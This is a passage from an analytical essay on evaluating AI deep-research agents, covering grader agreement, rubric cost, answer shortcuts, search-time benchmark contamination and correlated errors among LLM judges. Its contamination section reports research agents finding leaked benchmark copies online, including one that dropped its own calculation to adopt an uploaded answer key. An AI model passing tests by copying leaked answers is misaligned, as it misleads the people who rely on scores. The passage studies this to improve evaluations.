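Two identical verdicts score 1, a tie against a win or loss scores 0.5, and opposite verdicts score 0. The average was 70.8%, but the share of identical verdicts could be lower because half-agreements also raise the average. For example, seven identical verdicts and three opposite ones average 70%, and so do five identical verdicts, four half-agreements and one opposite. Two graders who chose at random among the three verdicts would average 56%. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work is easiest to tell from a professional's, so experts may agree less as the systems improve.

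GDPval's requests also give the model more information than most clients would. Reviewers rated 89% of them as well specified. GPT-5 did worse in a separate experiment that cut requests to an average of 42% of their original length, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Anna's question was short, and the hard part of answering it was seeing what she hadn't asked.

Later versions have replaced the human graders with language models. Artificial Analysis runs one called GDPval-AA v2.1. *WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, includes the judge's instructions, which are to choose which of two anonymous submissions better fulfills the task. The verdicts are used to calculate an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players. The paper's two highest-rated agents are 47 points apart, which on the usual Elo scale means the higher-rated one would win about 57%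 of the time. Such a rating ranks AI systems against each other but no longer shows how often they match a professional. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) still compares AI work with a professional's and uses a model only as the judge. It tested three such judges, and each pair agreed 72% to 77% of the time.

### What an expert's hour costs

Expert judgment is expensive. A first review in GDPval took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at median wages, about a quarter of the cost of doing the work from scratch. The team took three attempts from each model on each of 220 tasks and had three experts judge each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Even at one hour each, these would cost about $94,000 per model at the same wage, and experienced professionals charge more than the median.

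A rubric reduces this cost the most, because an expert writes it only once. Checking sources is also cheaper. Supporters of expert judgment can accept both for routine testing and have experts grade a sample to check whether the cheaper graders are accurate. Patwardhan and colleagues did something similar. They built an automated grader that agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about 5 percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. They still don't consider it a full substitute for experts. The grader was based on GPT-5, and it agreed with the experts less on work by OpenAI's stronger models.

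High costs also lead to small samples. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for research ideas few scientists would think of, and evaluates AI-written research reports based on those ideas. In its survey, pairs of experts who judged the same reports reportedly agreed 58% of the time, but there were only 50 judgments and ten pairs. If each expert was choosing between two reports, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. With 50 independent comparisons, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 14 points, so the survey can't show whether the experts agreed more often than chance. The merit of an unusual research idea is also much more open to dispute than the date by which Anna has to sell.

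A longer rubric doesn't make up for a small sample of questions. Forty marks on one memo describe that memo in detail but are weak evidence of how the system would handle the next client. The same is true of checking forty links in the memo. Either method helps only if testers spend the money they save on more questions.

### Taste, and links that nobody opens

An expert who prefers one report to another may be responding to its layout. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 came first overall and stood out for formatting and slide design, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Experts who rejected GPT-5's work did so mainly because of its formatting. When the researchers gave GPT-5 instructions for checking its work more carefully, most of them about appearance, its win rate rose by 5 points. Style can also reveal which model produced the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in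 the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, so experts with a favorite model may have recognized it.

The reply is that presentation is part of professional work. Anna could have lost her tax break because the memo's deadline was buried in a footnote. Epoch made a similar complaint about a chart by Claude Fable 5.1, which was so crowded that it failed to communicate. But a client who cares most about correct numbers needs to know whether an answer lost a comparison because of its accuracy or its presentation, and a win rate alone doesn't show that. A rubric can solve this by scoring the two separately, although someone still has to decide how much each should count. A source check also helps, because a claim's layout doesn't affect whether the linked page supports it.

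Experts may also fail to open the sources. Paid experts with an hour per answer probably check more links than the ordinary users in Ding and colleagues' experiment, but the time they take doesn't show what they read. Expertise could make the problem worse, because an adviser who already knows that both of Anna's dates qualify has less reason to click the link.

This is the objection a source check answers best. A rubric helps only if it has a criterion for citations and the grader opens the links to score it. Someone without a tax license can open every link in the memo beforehand and note which ones fail. The adviser can then read the memo with those notes and spend the hour judging whether Anna could safely act on it.

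## Does a correct answer show that the research was done?

Suppose Anna asks for the last month in which she can close, and the agent answers "August 2027" without opening a page, because the model learned the residence rule in training. The answer is right, so it gets full marks on a test that grades only final answers. Supporters of such tests see nothing wrong with this, because a client pays for a correct answer and two good researchers may reach it in different ways. Others, including Yu and colleagues, want graders to also examine how the agent reached the answer, in case it was right by luck.

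The dispute matters because people use a test score to predict how a system will do on the next client's question, and a shortcut that worked in the test may not be available for that question.

### Five ways around the research

Shortcuts differ in how much use they would be outside the test. The examples in this table are invented.

| Shortcut | Example | Would it help a real client? |
|---|---|---|
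| Recall without searching | The model remembers the residence rule | Often, until the rule changes |
| A clue that identifies the answer at once | A question about an obscure book includes its ISBN | Yes, if the client has the ISBN |
| Steps that can be skipped | A search for the last clue finds the film, so the system never identifies the scholar | Sometimes |
| An existing page with the solution | A tax blog has worked through a sale with the same dates | Yes, if the blog is right |
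| The test itself, found online | A copy of the benchmark lists the question and its answer | No |

Of these shortcuts, only the last is useless to every client. A good researcher starts by looking for an existing solution. A benchmark that rules this out tests something narrower, which is whether a system can combine evidence that nobody has combined before.

Models often answer from memory even on tests designed for web search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) took all tools away from six models and gave each four tries at every question. On BrowseComp, the models got between 20.4% and 44.5% of the questions right at least once. Allowing four tries raises the score, since a model with a 14% chance on every try would reach about 45%. Even so, some of the BrowseComp answers credited to searching must come from memory.

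The researchers then took a fixed collection of documents, removed everything that supported the right answer, and let the models search the rest. The average score fell to 6.2%, from 26.1% without any tools. They conclude that models guess from memory and use search mainly to confirm the guess. That is plausible, but a careful researcher would also drop a guess after finding no support for it. The remaining documents also included some chosen to mislead.

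### Testing the question before the system

*Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* describes how QuestBench's question writers check each question for three shortcuts before submitting it. They first search for combinations of the question's terms in several search engines, to make sure no page already gives the answer by the same route. They also replace any detail that identifies the answer by itself, such as an ISBN, with several descriptions that identify it only when combined. Finally, they search for the first and last clues together to see whether a system could skip the steps between them. In the last round of review, other people try at least three differently worded searches.

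These checks require little more than the reviewers' time, but they make questions less natural, because a client who had the ISBN would give it. Three searches are also few for these systems; GPT-5.5 averaged 41 searches and page visits per question. None of the three checks tests whether a model already knows the answer.

*WILDTRACE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether models can answer a question without reading the source. Its questions cover long incident reports and little-known novels, and the system being graded receives the whole document. Before accepting a question, the researchers put it to strong models without the document. They rejected 38% of the candidate questions in this closed-book test because the models could still produce the core of the answer.

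They also removed the clues one at a time. They kept a question only if removing any clue made the answer uncertain and no single clue gave the full answer. One question that passed compares two episodes in which missing letters make an innocent character look guilty. Two of its five clues come about 9% of the way through the text and the other three after 80%. A reader without the first two can't know that an aunt burned the letters.

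Only 481 of 3,506 candidates passed all the checks. WildTrace supplies the document, so it tests reading rather than searching, but a web benchmark could use both probes.

*iAGENTBENCH* (Dammu, Roosta and colleagues, 2026) applies clue removal to web questions about topics in the news. Its software groups the pages on a topic into themes and writes questions that need at least two themes and a link between them. Three LLM judges then decide whether a question would become unanswerable if everything from one theme were removed.

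Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model now more than a year old, answered 58.4% of a sample of 500 questions without search and 64.8% with the first page of search results. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the first page of results raised its score from 24.0% to 74.0%. The judges had considered only whether the question needed each theme in the supplied evidence, but a model trained on text about the events may be able to answer without any of that evidence. Clue removal therefore can't replace a closed-book probe.

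### A copy of the exam on the web

A question that passes all these checks can still become worthless once somebody posts its answer online. Search-time contamination happens when a system finds the test question, its context or its answer on the web while being tested. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They ran three of Perplexity's search systems on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Then they checked the logs to see whether the systems had found copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

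The systems retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and for 1% to 4% in the other two sets. In one log, a system calculated a wrong answer, found the official one in a copy that a third party had uploaded, and adopted it.

When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak had added only about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam. Comparing each question with itself is a sound way to measure the effect, but each system had fewer than 90 affected questions per benchmark.

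Han and colleagues also limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with the full web, so later pages had helped. Some of those pages may have been legitimate sources, and Perplexity's date filter missed pages without a date. In these tests, from mid-2025, Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's systems almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Han and colleagues also ask whether models can detect when they are being tested, but they didn't study this.

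### Six medical benchmarks

A search for Hugging Face addresses misses copies of the test questions hosted elsewhere, and a system may retrieve a copy without seeing the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) therefore separates three levels of leakage.

| Level | What the system finds | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A web address that points to a benchmark or an exam site | Software compares the address with a list of patterns |
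| Question context | The question's wording or source passage, without the answer | Software measures the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question, relative to the question's length |
| Explicit answer | The question together with its correct answer | An LLM judge looks for long word-for-word overlap with the answer beside it |

The first detector is so loose that it could flag a page about blood tests, because its patterns include the words "test" and "question". The third is much stricter, and the researchers compared it with human labels on the first 160 questions of Medbullets, a set of practice questions for US medical licensing exams. It found 83.3% of the leaks (recall), and everything it flagged was a leak (100% precision).

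But the recall figure is based on very few leaks. The judge flagged only ten steps in the Medbullets set, so the 83.3% must be 5 out of 6 leaks or 10 out of 12. On MedQA, another set of US licensing questions, people checked only the flagged cases and confirmed about 95% of them, so the number of missed leaks is unknown.

Most of the tests used Tongyi Deep Research, an open system from Alibaba that records every search and page visit. In this table, a question is flagged if the system found at least a suspicious address for it.

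| Benchmark | Questions | Answer leaked | Accuracy without web | Accuracy with web | Unflagged questions, with web | Flagged questions, with web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 88.0% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 95.7% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
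| Humanity's Last Exam (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% | 20.8% | 29.2% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% | 74.4% | 80.0% |

The older sets generally leaked more. MedMCQA dates from 2022. Its questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, and exam-preparation sites have copied them widely.

Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated accuracy by up to 4% on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That matches the difference between the system's overall accuracy there, 24.8%, and its accuracy on unflagged questions, 20.8%. For inflation to reach 4%, contamination would have to account for six of the 37 correct answers. But the system found a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions. For most of the other flagged questions, it had found only a suspicious web address. The gap between flagged and unflagged questions also has a margin of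 error of about ±14 points, so the 4% figure is weak evidence of inflation.

### Were the leaked questions equally hard?

The estimate also assumes, as Wang and colleagues state, that contaminated and clean questions are about equally hard. This is doubtful, because a system that can't find an answer keeps searching, and each further search is another chance to reach an exam site. Flagged questions would then be harder than average, which would explain why the system did 4 to 5 points worse on them in MedQA and MedMCQA. But flagged questions could also be easier, since a question with many copies online may cover material the model already knows.

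On MedMCQA, the estimated effect of leaked answers depends on how well the system would have done without them. It found leaked answers to 507 questions and got about 95% of those questions right. If it would otherwise have gotten 85% of them right, as it did on the remaining questions, the leaks added about 2.5 points to its overall score. If it would have gotten only 72% right, its score without the web, they added more than 5. In both cases, most of the 15 points it gained from the web came from something other than the leaks.

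Wang and colleagues also tracked the system's tentative answer at each step, so they could compare answers to the same question before and after a leak. On MedMCQA, the tentative answer was correct 19% of the time before a leak and 79% of the time after it. The 19% understates what the system knew, because steps without a tentative answer counted as wrong. A survival analysis estimated that a leak multiplied the chance of reaching the right answer at any later step by between 2.2 (on Medbullets) and 8.9 (on Humanity's Last Exam). The higher estimate is based on five leaks and has a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 to 32.

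A system that finds a leaked answer can use it, but this doesn't always change its score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It got 99% right with web search and 97% without, so everything it found on the web added only 2 points. Leaked answers could raise the score much more on a test where the underlying model does worse without search.

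Step Deep Research, another commercial system, opened such pages for nine of the 100 questions. A third, Valyu, opened none, apparently because it searches selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. Wang and colleagues then tested Valyu on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, and found leaks for 65 of 100 questions (elsewhere they give 78%). Whether these leaks count as contamination is debatable, because a doctor with the same question would also look for the paper that answers it.

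### What the defenses cost

One defense is to give every system the same fixed collection of web pages. BrowseComp-Plus does this for BrowseComp, with 830 questions and a set of documents that people have checked, according to *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026). Chen (2026) argues that tests on the live web are unfair because pages come and go and commercial search engines don't disclose how they rank results. A fixed collection solves both problems and can leave out copies of the test. But someone has to build it, and it can't be used to test how a system handles recent changes to pages.

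Searching a fixed collection instead of the live web may also change the scores. DRBench Pro uses a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Huang and colleagues compared their local setup with an open-source research system that searches the live web. On 24 cases, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 11.67 points higher overall with the live-web system. The two setups also used different software to direct the model's research, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the web.

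Blocking particular sites is easier but incomplete. Wang and colleagues' list of suspicious sites includes flashcard collections, homework services and GitHub, where programmers share code, so blocking them all would also remove legitimate sources. Some benchmark owners require users to register, or add marker text so that developers can keep the test out of training data, but Han and colleagues found copies that third parties had uploaded without either protection. QuestBench's questions are on Hugging Face, so anyone who uses them now should at least block that site.

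Private questions are safer as long as they stay private, but outsiders can't check their answer keys, and audits of Humanity's Last Exam have shown how often a key can be wrong. Publishing search logs helps others spot shortcuts, but Han and colleagues warn that the logs can leak the questions.

Using fresh questions avoids both recall and old copies. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before it was built. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. The researchers report a drop of 25 to 40 points, but their table shows 14 to 36. People limited to web search solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's, which suggests that the new ones aren't simply harder.

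But models trained since *LiveBrowseComp* appeared in May 2026 may have learned some of its answers in training, and replacing the questions takes a lot of work. Three people attempted each one, and the team dropped it if any of them succeeded within half an hour. Dammu and colleagues can generate new questions with software, but they must pay for searches and model calls each time.

### What a search log can prove

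Reading a system's log is the most direct way to find out how it reached its answer. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where each search query came from on BrowseComp-Plus. More than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a page it had retrieved. When a search returned supporting evidence, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

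The second finding points to a weakness that a final answer can hide. The first is harder to interpret, because experts also begin with a guess. A lawyer who suspects that a particular case applies will search for it by name. That is sound research if the lawyer reads the case and changes course when it doesn't fit. A grader therefore needs both access to the log and a rule for judging it, but for the commercial systems Wang and colleagues could see only the final output, summaries and visited addresses.

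Missing records also limited a recent audit of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ranks AI agents on tasks such as coding, web navigation and customer service. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked whether answers to each of nine benchmark setups could have leaked through training data, searches during the test, or the testing software. They did not have enough evidence to rule out leakage in any of the 27 assessments.

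They confirmed leaks in only four setups, all caused by the testing software. They confirmed none through web search, although they judged that route open in seven setups and partly open in the other two. Of the 40 searches they ran about 20 coding tasks, seven led directly to the solution and another 23 led to part of it. An agent could often have found an answer by searching, but that doesn't prove that any agent did.

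The same audit tested for memorization by comparing coding tasks from a benchmark with similar tasks from the same projects. Without web access, GPT-4.1 was 10 points better at naming the file to change in the benchmark tasks than in the similar ones. The 95% confidence interval ran from −3 to 23 points, so the result is inconclusive.

### An experiment to settle it

Researchers could settle much of this by running the same system on the same questions under four conditions:

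1. no web access
2. a fixed collection that contains the necessary evidence but no copy of the test
3. the live web, with every known copy of the test blocked
4. the live web without restrictions

The difference between the last two conditions would measure how much the known copies help, and the difference between the first and third would measure how much other pages help. The fixed collection would let other teams repeat the test later. Nobody would have to assume that leaked and clean questions are equally hard, because every question would appear in every condition. Han and colleagues ran part of this test, but with older systems and only one site blocked. Wang and colleagues turned all web access on and off, and turning it off removed legitimate sources along with the leaks.

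The experiment would need a large set of questions. If a tenth of the verdicts differed between two conditions, 149 questions would give a margin of error of about 5 points. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 1,000 questions.

In a second stage, the researchers would change a detail in each question so that the answer changes too, for example by moving Anna's closing date to December 2027. A system could no longer succeed by finding a copy of the original test, or by misreading the rule and getting lucky. The researchers would then check whether the original final-answer score predicts success on the changed questions better when combined with a reading of the logs. If the logs didn't improve the prediction, testers could save the expense of reading them; otherwise, a correct answer alone would not be enough evidence of competence.

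## Do graders agree, and does their agreement show they are right?

Even with a complete log, someone has to grade the report, and benchmark authors usually use an LLM judge. Two tax advisers may disagree about whether a memo warned Anna clearly enough about August 2027, and then no judge could agree with both. Authors therefore defend their judges by arguing that they agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. This is true of some benchmarks but not others. Even where it is true, it may not show that the judge is right, because graders can agree on a mistake.

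### Judges against experts

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 questions in law and finance, with rubrics written by professionals. For 101 of the questions, two experts and three LLM judges marked answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on each criterion. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. The average kappa with the two experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.603 for o4-mini, so the team chose the cheaper model, o4-mini, as its judge.

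Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) relied on a similar result to remove human graders entirely in *FinResearchBench II*. Three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, and three LLM judges marked 4,052 items, each consisting of one criterion applied to one report. The average kappa was 0.622 between analysts and 0.694 between judges and analysts.

Other researchers measured agreement differently. Sharma and colleagues used Macro-F1 to compare three judges with nine human annotators on 303 deep research reports. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) correlated judges' scores for expert-level reports with experts' ratings. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) had reviewers grade solutions to German law problems out of 100. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts said which of two reports on computer science they preferred,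 or called a tie. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, measured how far judges' grades were from experts' grades on essays, biology answers, replies to harmful requests and logs of AI agents.

| Study | What the graders marked | Measure | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Answers to 101 tasks | Kappa | 0.589 | 0.535–0.605 |
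| Same | Same | Macro-F1 | 0.813 | 0.765–0.802 |
| Luan and colleagues | 4,052 items | Kappa | 0.622 | 0.694 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 303 reports | Macro-F1, two grades | – | 0.72–0.76 |
| Same | Same | Macro-F1, three grades | – | 0.53–0.57 |
| Han and colleagues | 45 reports | Correlation | 0.81 | 0.63–0.73 |
| Hwang and colleagues | 600 pairs of reports | Same verdict | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Nagl and colleagues | 45 solutions | Average distance, out of 100 | 15.9 | 10.8 |
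| Dev and colleagues | Four sets of 48 to 596 responses | Average error, as a share of the scale | – | 4–13% |

The RAND row shows the errors of GPT-4.1 with a single prompt. The report's headline figure of 9 to 25 percentage points instead measures how much the single-prompt method reduced the error of weaker automated graders.

Judges don't always agree with experts as often as experts agree with each other. Hwang and colleagues compared their own figures with those of other benchmarks. Five benchmarks reported both kinds of agreement for overall preferences, and the judge's agreement with experts was lower in four of them. Where the gap was widest, experts agreed with each other 68% of the time and the judge agreed with them 50% of the time.

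### Why the rows can't be compared

Kappa depends on how often graders choose each verdict. The earlier example of 80% agreement gave a kappa of 0.375, but it would have been 0.60 if each grader had passed half the criteria instead of 80%. So a benchmark with many criteria that nearly every report meets can have a lower kappa than another benchmark, even if its graders disagree no more often.

Whether the judges or the experts score higher can also depend on the measure. In PRBench, the best judge scored slightly higher than the experts on kappa but slightly lower on Macro-F1. In DEER, the best version of the judges had a lower correlation with the experts than the experts had with each other (0.73 against 0.81), but it agreed with the experts about which of two reports was better more often than they agreed with each other (84% against 79%).

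The drop of about 20 points in ResearchRubrics, when graders could also mark a criterion as partly met, is due in part to the lower score expected from guessing. If all grades are equally common, a grader who guesses at random gets a Macro-F1 of 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three. That difference could explain nearly all of the fall in the average across the nine combinations of judge and system, from 0.73 to 0.55. Agreement still fell as a share of the possible improvement over guessing, from about 0.46 to 0.32. Partial credit therefore seems to make graders less consistent, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

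Graders also agree more when they answer the same question. In a comparison by Hwang and colleagues, the judge scored how much of the necessary content each report covered, while experts gave their overall preferences. The judge and experts favored the same report in only about 25% of pairs. When the experts rated coverage instead, agreement rose to about 60%. A rubric gives both graders the same narrow question, so they should agree more than if asked for an overall opinion, whether or not the rubric covers the right things.

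Agreement also depends on how different the reports are. Hwang and colleagues' judge agreed with experts on 83.7% of comparisons between a strong system and a weak one, but on only 43.4% of comparisons between the two best systems. This matters because people usually consult a benchmark to choose between leading systems, whose reports are hard to tell apart.

Finally, averaging makes agreement look better because it cancels out individual errors. On the same 4,052 items, the kappa between one judge and one analyst averaged 0.694, but the kappa between the two groups' majority verdicts was 0.81. In BenGER, the judge was 10.8 points from the average of three reviewers, while any two reviewers were 15.9 points apart on average. But a human reviewer would also have been closer to the average than to a single colleague. If the grades follow a normal distribution, a fourth reviewer would be about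 13 points from the other three's average, so the judge's advantage is probably closer to 2 points than to 5.

### What a unanimity filter removes

Luan and colleagues had language models, rather than experts, draft 14,450 criteria from the reports of ten commercial products on 104 financial questions. They kept a criterion only if GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with each other on the verdict for each of the ten reports. Only 3,687 criteria passed. They then removed 1,087 that didn't distinguish between the products, which left 2,600.

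The first filter is stricter than it may sound. In the sample that the analysts also marked, the three judges were unanimous on 85% of items. If disagreements were independent, only about 20% of criteria (0.85¹⁰) would get through ten reports without one. The actual share was 26%. So the filter must have removed many criteria that the judges usually marked alike, because they disagreed on one or two borderline reports.

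It probably removed the most from the criteria about insight, which matter most to an expert reader. When the researchers ran the same judge three times, its verdict changed on 10% of those criteria and on 7% of the criteria about following instructions. In Anna's case, it would probably keep "gives August 2027 as the deadline" but might remove "makes the deadline hard to miss". Yet the tax adviser in the earlier example refused to send the memo because it hid the deadline in a footnote.

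The second filter removed 1,056 criteria that every report met, which is reasonable for ranking products, but it also removed 31 that no report met. If all ten reports left out Anna's deadline, the filter would remove a criterion about it, and a model working from those reports might not have written one in the first place. The filter didn't change the product ranking, but it lowered the leading product's pass rate from 70% to 59%, so the pass rate is a poor measure of how good a report is in absolute terms.

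The researchers call the surviving criteria "gold", by which they mean reproducible and informative, not proven correct. In their data, the three judges were unanimous on 3,436 items, but at least one analyst disagreed with them on 607 of these (18%), including 38 on which all three analysts gave the opposite verdict.

### How much detail a judge needs

The evidence is mixed on whether splitting a vague criterion into smaller ones reduces disagreement among graders. In DEER, five LLM judges first gave each report an overall score, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.63 with the experts' ratings. The researchers then added the rest of their method in stages.

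| What the judges received | Correlation with experts | Agreement among the judges (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Broad dimensions, such as analytical soundness | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 101 detailed criteria, the same for every task | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| An expert's notes on the task as well | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Alpha uses the same scale as kappa. The fall from 0.66 to 0.64 is too small to show that detailed criteria do harm, since the judges' individual correlations varied by much more and there were only 45 reports. The improvement with the expert's notes is more convincing because it appears in every measure. Unlike the 101 general criteria, the notes list what an adequate report on that particular question should contain, so they give the judge information it might lack.

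The second row also gives a reason not to treat agreement among judges as proof that they are right. When the judges received broad dimensions, they agreed with each other less than before but with the experts slightly more.

The RAND study supports grading with a single, simple prompt. Dev and colleagues compared a prompt containing the whole rubric with more elaborate methods, including one in which a language model split the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, splitting the rubric raised the average error on replies to harmful requests from 10% of the scale to 24%, but made almost no difference on student essays. For the biology questions, experts had already written lists of up to 22 items. Marking those items one at a time helped the weaker judges, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 26% to 16%. GPT-4.1 did slightly better with the whole list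 at once. None of the four datasets contains deep research reports, and all the judges are old models.

ResearchRubrics suggests a likely explanation, that the source of the detail matters more than the amount. Short examples inside the criteria raised Macro-F1 by 1 to 4 points. When a language model expanded the criteria with its own qualifications and examples, agreement fell by 15 to 22 points. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewriting changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. RAND's split criteria also came from a language model, while the helpful notes in DEER came from experts. An expert's extra sentence about Anna's deadline would probably help a judge more than ten generated sentences about clarity and completeness.

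### Twenty-four points apart

Some disagreement remains even when experts write the criteria carefully. In BenGER, three reviewers graded each solution on a ten-dimension rubric without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. A solution's highest and lowest grades differed by 23.9 points on average. The pass mark is 50, so a solution near that mark could easily pass with one reviewer and fail with another.

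Nagl and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, could replace one of the blind reviewers, using the grades given by the person who wrote each problem as the reference. They compared how far the judge's grades were from the reference with how far each of the five reviewers' grades were. The judge matched or beat three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, which was enough to pass the test, but it matched none of them on AI-written solutions.

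The second result is the relevant one because a deep research benchmark grades only AI-written text, but it is weak evidence because there were only five reviewers. Three successes out of five are compatible with a true rate from 15% to 95%, and zero out of five with a rate of up to about 52%. These ranges overlap, so the test can't establish a difference by itself. But all six judges tested did worse on AI-written solutions, and GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with the blind reviewers fell from 0.76 to 0.64. A benchmark that validates its judge on human writing should therefore repeat the check on AI reports.

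### Wrong together

Agreement with experts can be evidence that a judge is accurate. Suppose that each expert gives the right verdict with probability *a* and the judge with probability *b*, that there are only two possible verdicts, and that all of them make mistakes independently. The judge and an expert agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Two experts agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If experts are right more than half the time, the first probability is higher than the second exactly when *b* is greater than *a*, so a judge that agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other must be more accurate than they are.

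In FinResearchBench II, two analysts gave the same verdict 81.1% of the time, and a judge and an analyst agreed 84.8% of the time. If verdicts are yes-or-no, the analysts are equally accurate, and all the graders make errors independently, then each analyst would be right about 89% of the time and the judge about 94%.

But the calculation fails if the graders' mistakes aren't independent. Two graders who are each right 90% of the time, and who make mistakes independently, agree on 82% of verdicts. A less accurate pair, each right only 80% of the time, agrees more often, on 90% of verdicts, if they make three-quarters of their mistakes together.

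Suppose a memo tells Anna that she has five years from the day she moved out, until August 2029. The real rule also involves a five-year period, so the wrong deadline sounds right. Two graders who half remember the rule would both pass the memo, and so might two models trained on the same loosely worded web pages. Kappa measures only how well the graders agree, so it would not reveal an error they share.

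There is now good evidence that LLM judges share mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on pairs of responses with a known preferred answer. In one dataset, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges that each had an error rate of 8% would both be wrong on 0.64% of pairs. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5%, so when one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

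The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges, *ρ* is 0.56, so the effective number is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. More judges of the same kind could not raise it above 1 / 0.56, or about 1.8. Ten older, weaker judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The formula measures how much certainty the votes add, not how often the majority is right.

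*FinResearchBench II* also relies on three leading models from different companies. If their errors are as closely related as those of Hossain and colleagues' judges, a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges. The figure of 1.4 may not apply here, though, because judging preference pairs differs from judging criteria about financial reports.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found a similar pattern with rubrics. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, they gave 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion to three LLM judges and to Jev, a model that returns probabilities without an explanation. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were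 independent. The researchers note that noisy human labels, or a shared tendency to grade more strictly than people do, could also make judges agree more with each other than with the labels. The texts included essays, dialogues and chatbot replies, but no deep research reports.

More capable judges may still agree on wrong grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more closely correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

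Hwang and colleagues offer more direct evidence on research reports. In a follow-up check, 15 researchers and the LLM judge assessed whether citations fully supported 80 claims. They gave the same verdict on 69% of the claims, and in 85% of the disagreements the judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. These figures imply that the judge's overall pass rate was about 22 percentage points higher than the researchers'. Averaging over more claims wouldn't remove an error that goes mostly in one direction. Changing the judge might not help either. Across six other judge configurations, the judges' scores correlated strongly with one another, but agreement with experts' overall preferences stayed between 51% and 57%.

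The same study suggests that a judge may share the limits of graders who know a field only moderately well. The judge's overall scores agreed with experts on 65.0% of comparisons when the questions were near the experts' specialty, but on only 57.3% when the experts had written the questions about topics they knew intimately. These figures come from 60 and 75 comparisons, so the gap is well within the margin of error. On one measure, whether each paragraph was relevant, the judge agreed more with the experts who had written their own questions. The finding justifies testing judges against specialists but does not yet prove that the judges fall short.

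### Checking the verdicts that nobody disputes

More agreement studies of the same kind won't show whether graders are right, because they can't detect mistakes that every grader makes. Researchers need a set of verdicts that they have confirmed by investigation instead of by vote. Hossain and colleagues propose a small trusted set of this kind, which would show how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share.

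For deep research reports, specialists could check a few hundred criteria against the sources and record the passage that decides each verdict. They shouldn't see the judges' marks. When Hwang and colleagues showed experts where a judge had disagreed with them about relevance, along with its reasons where available, the experts kept their own view in only 15% to 17% of cases. Some had probably made a mistake, but others may have found the explanation persuasive.

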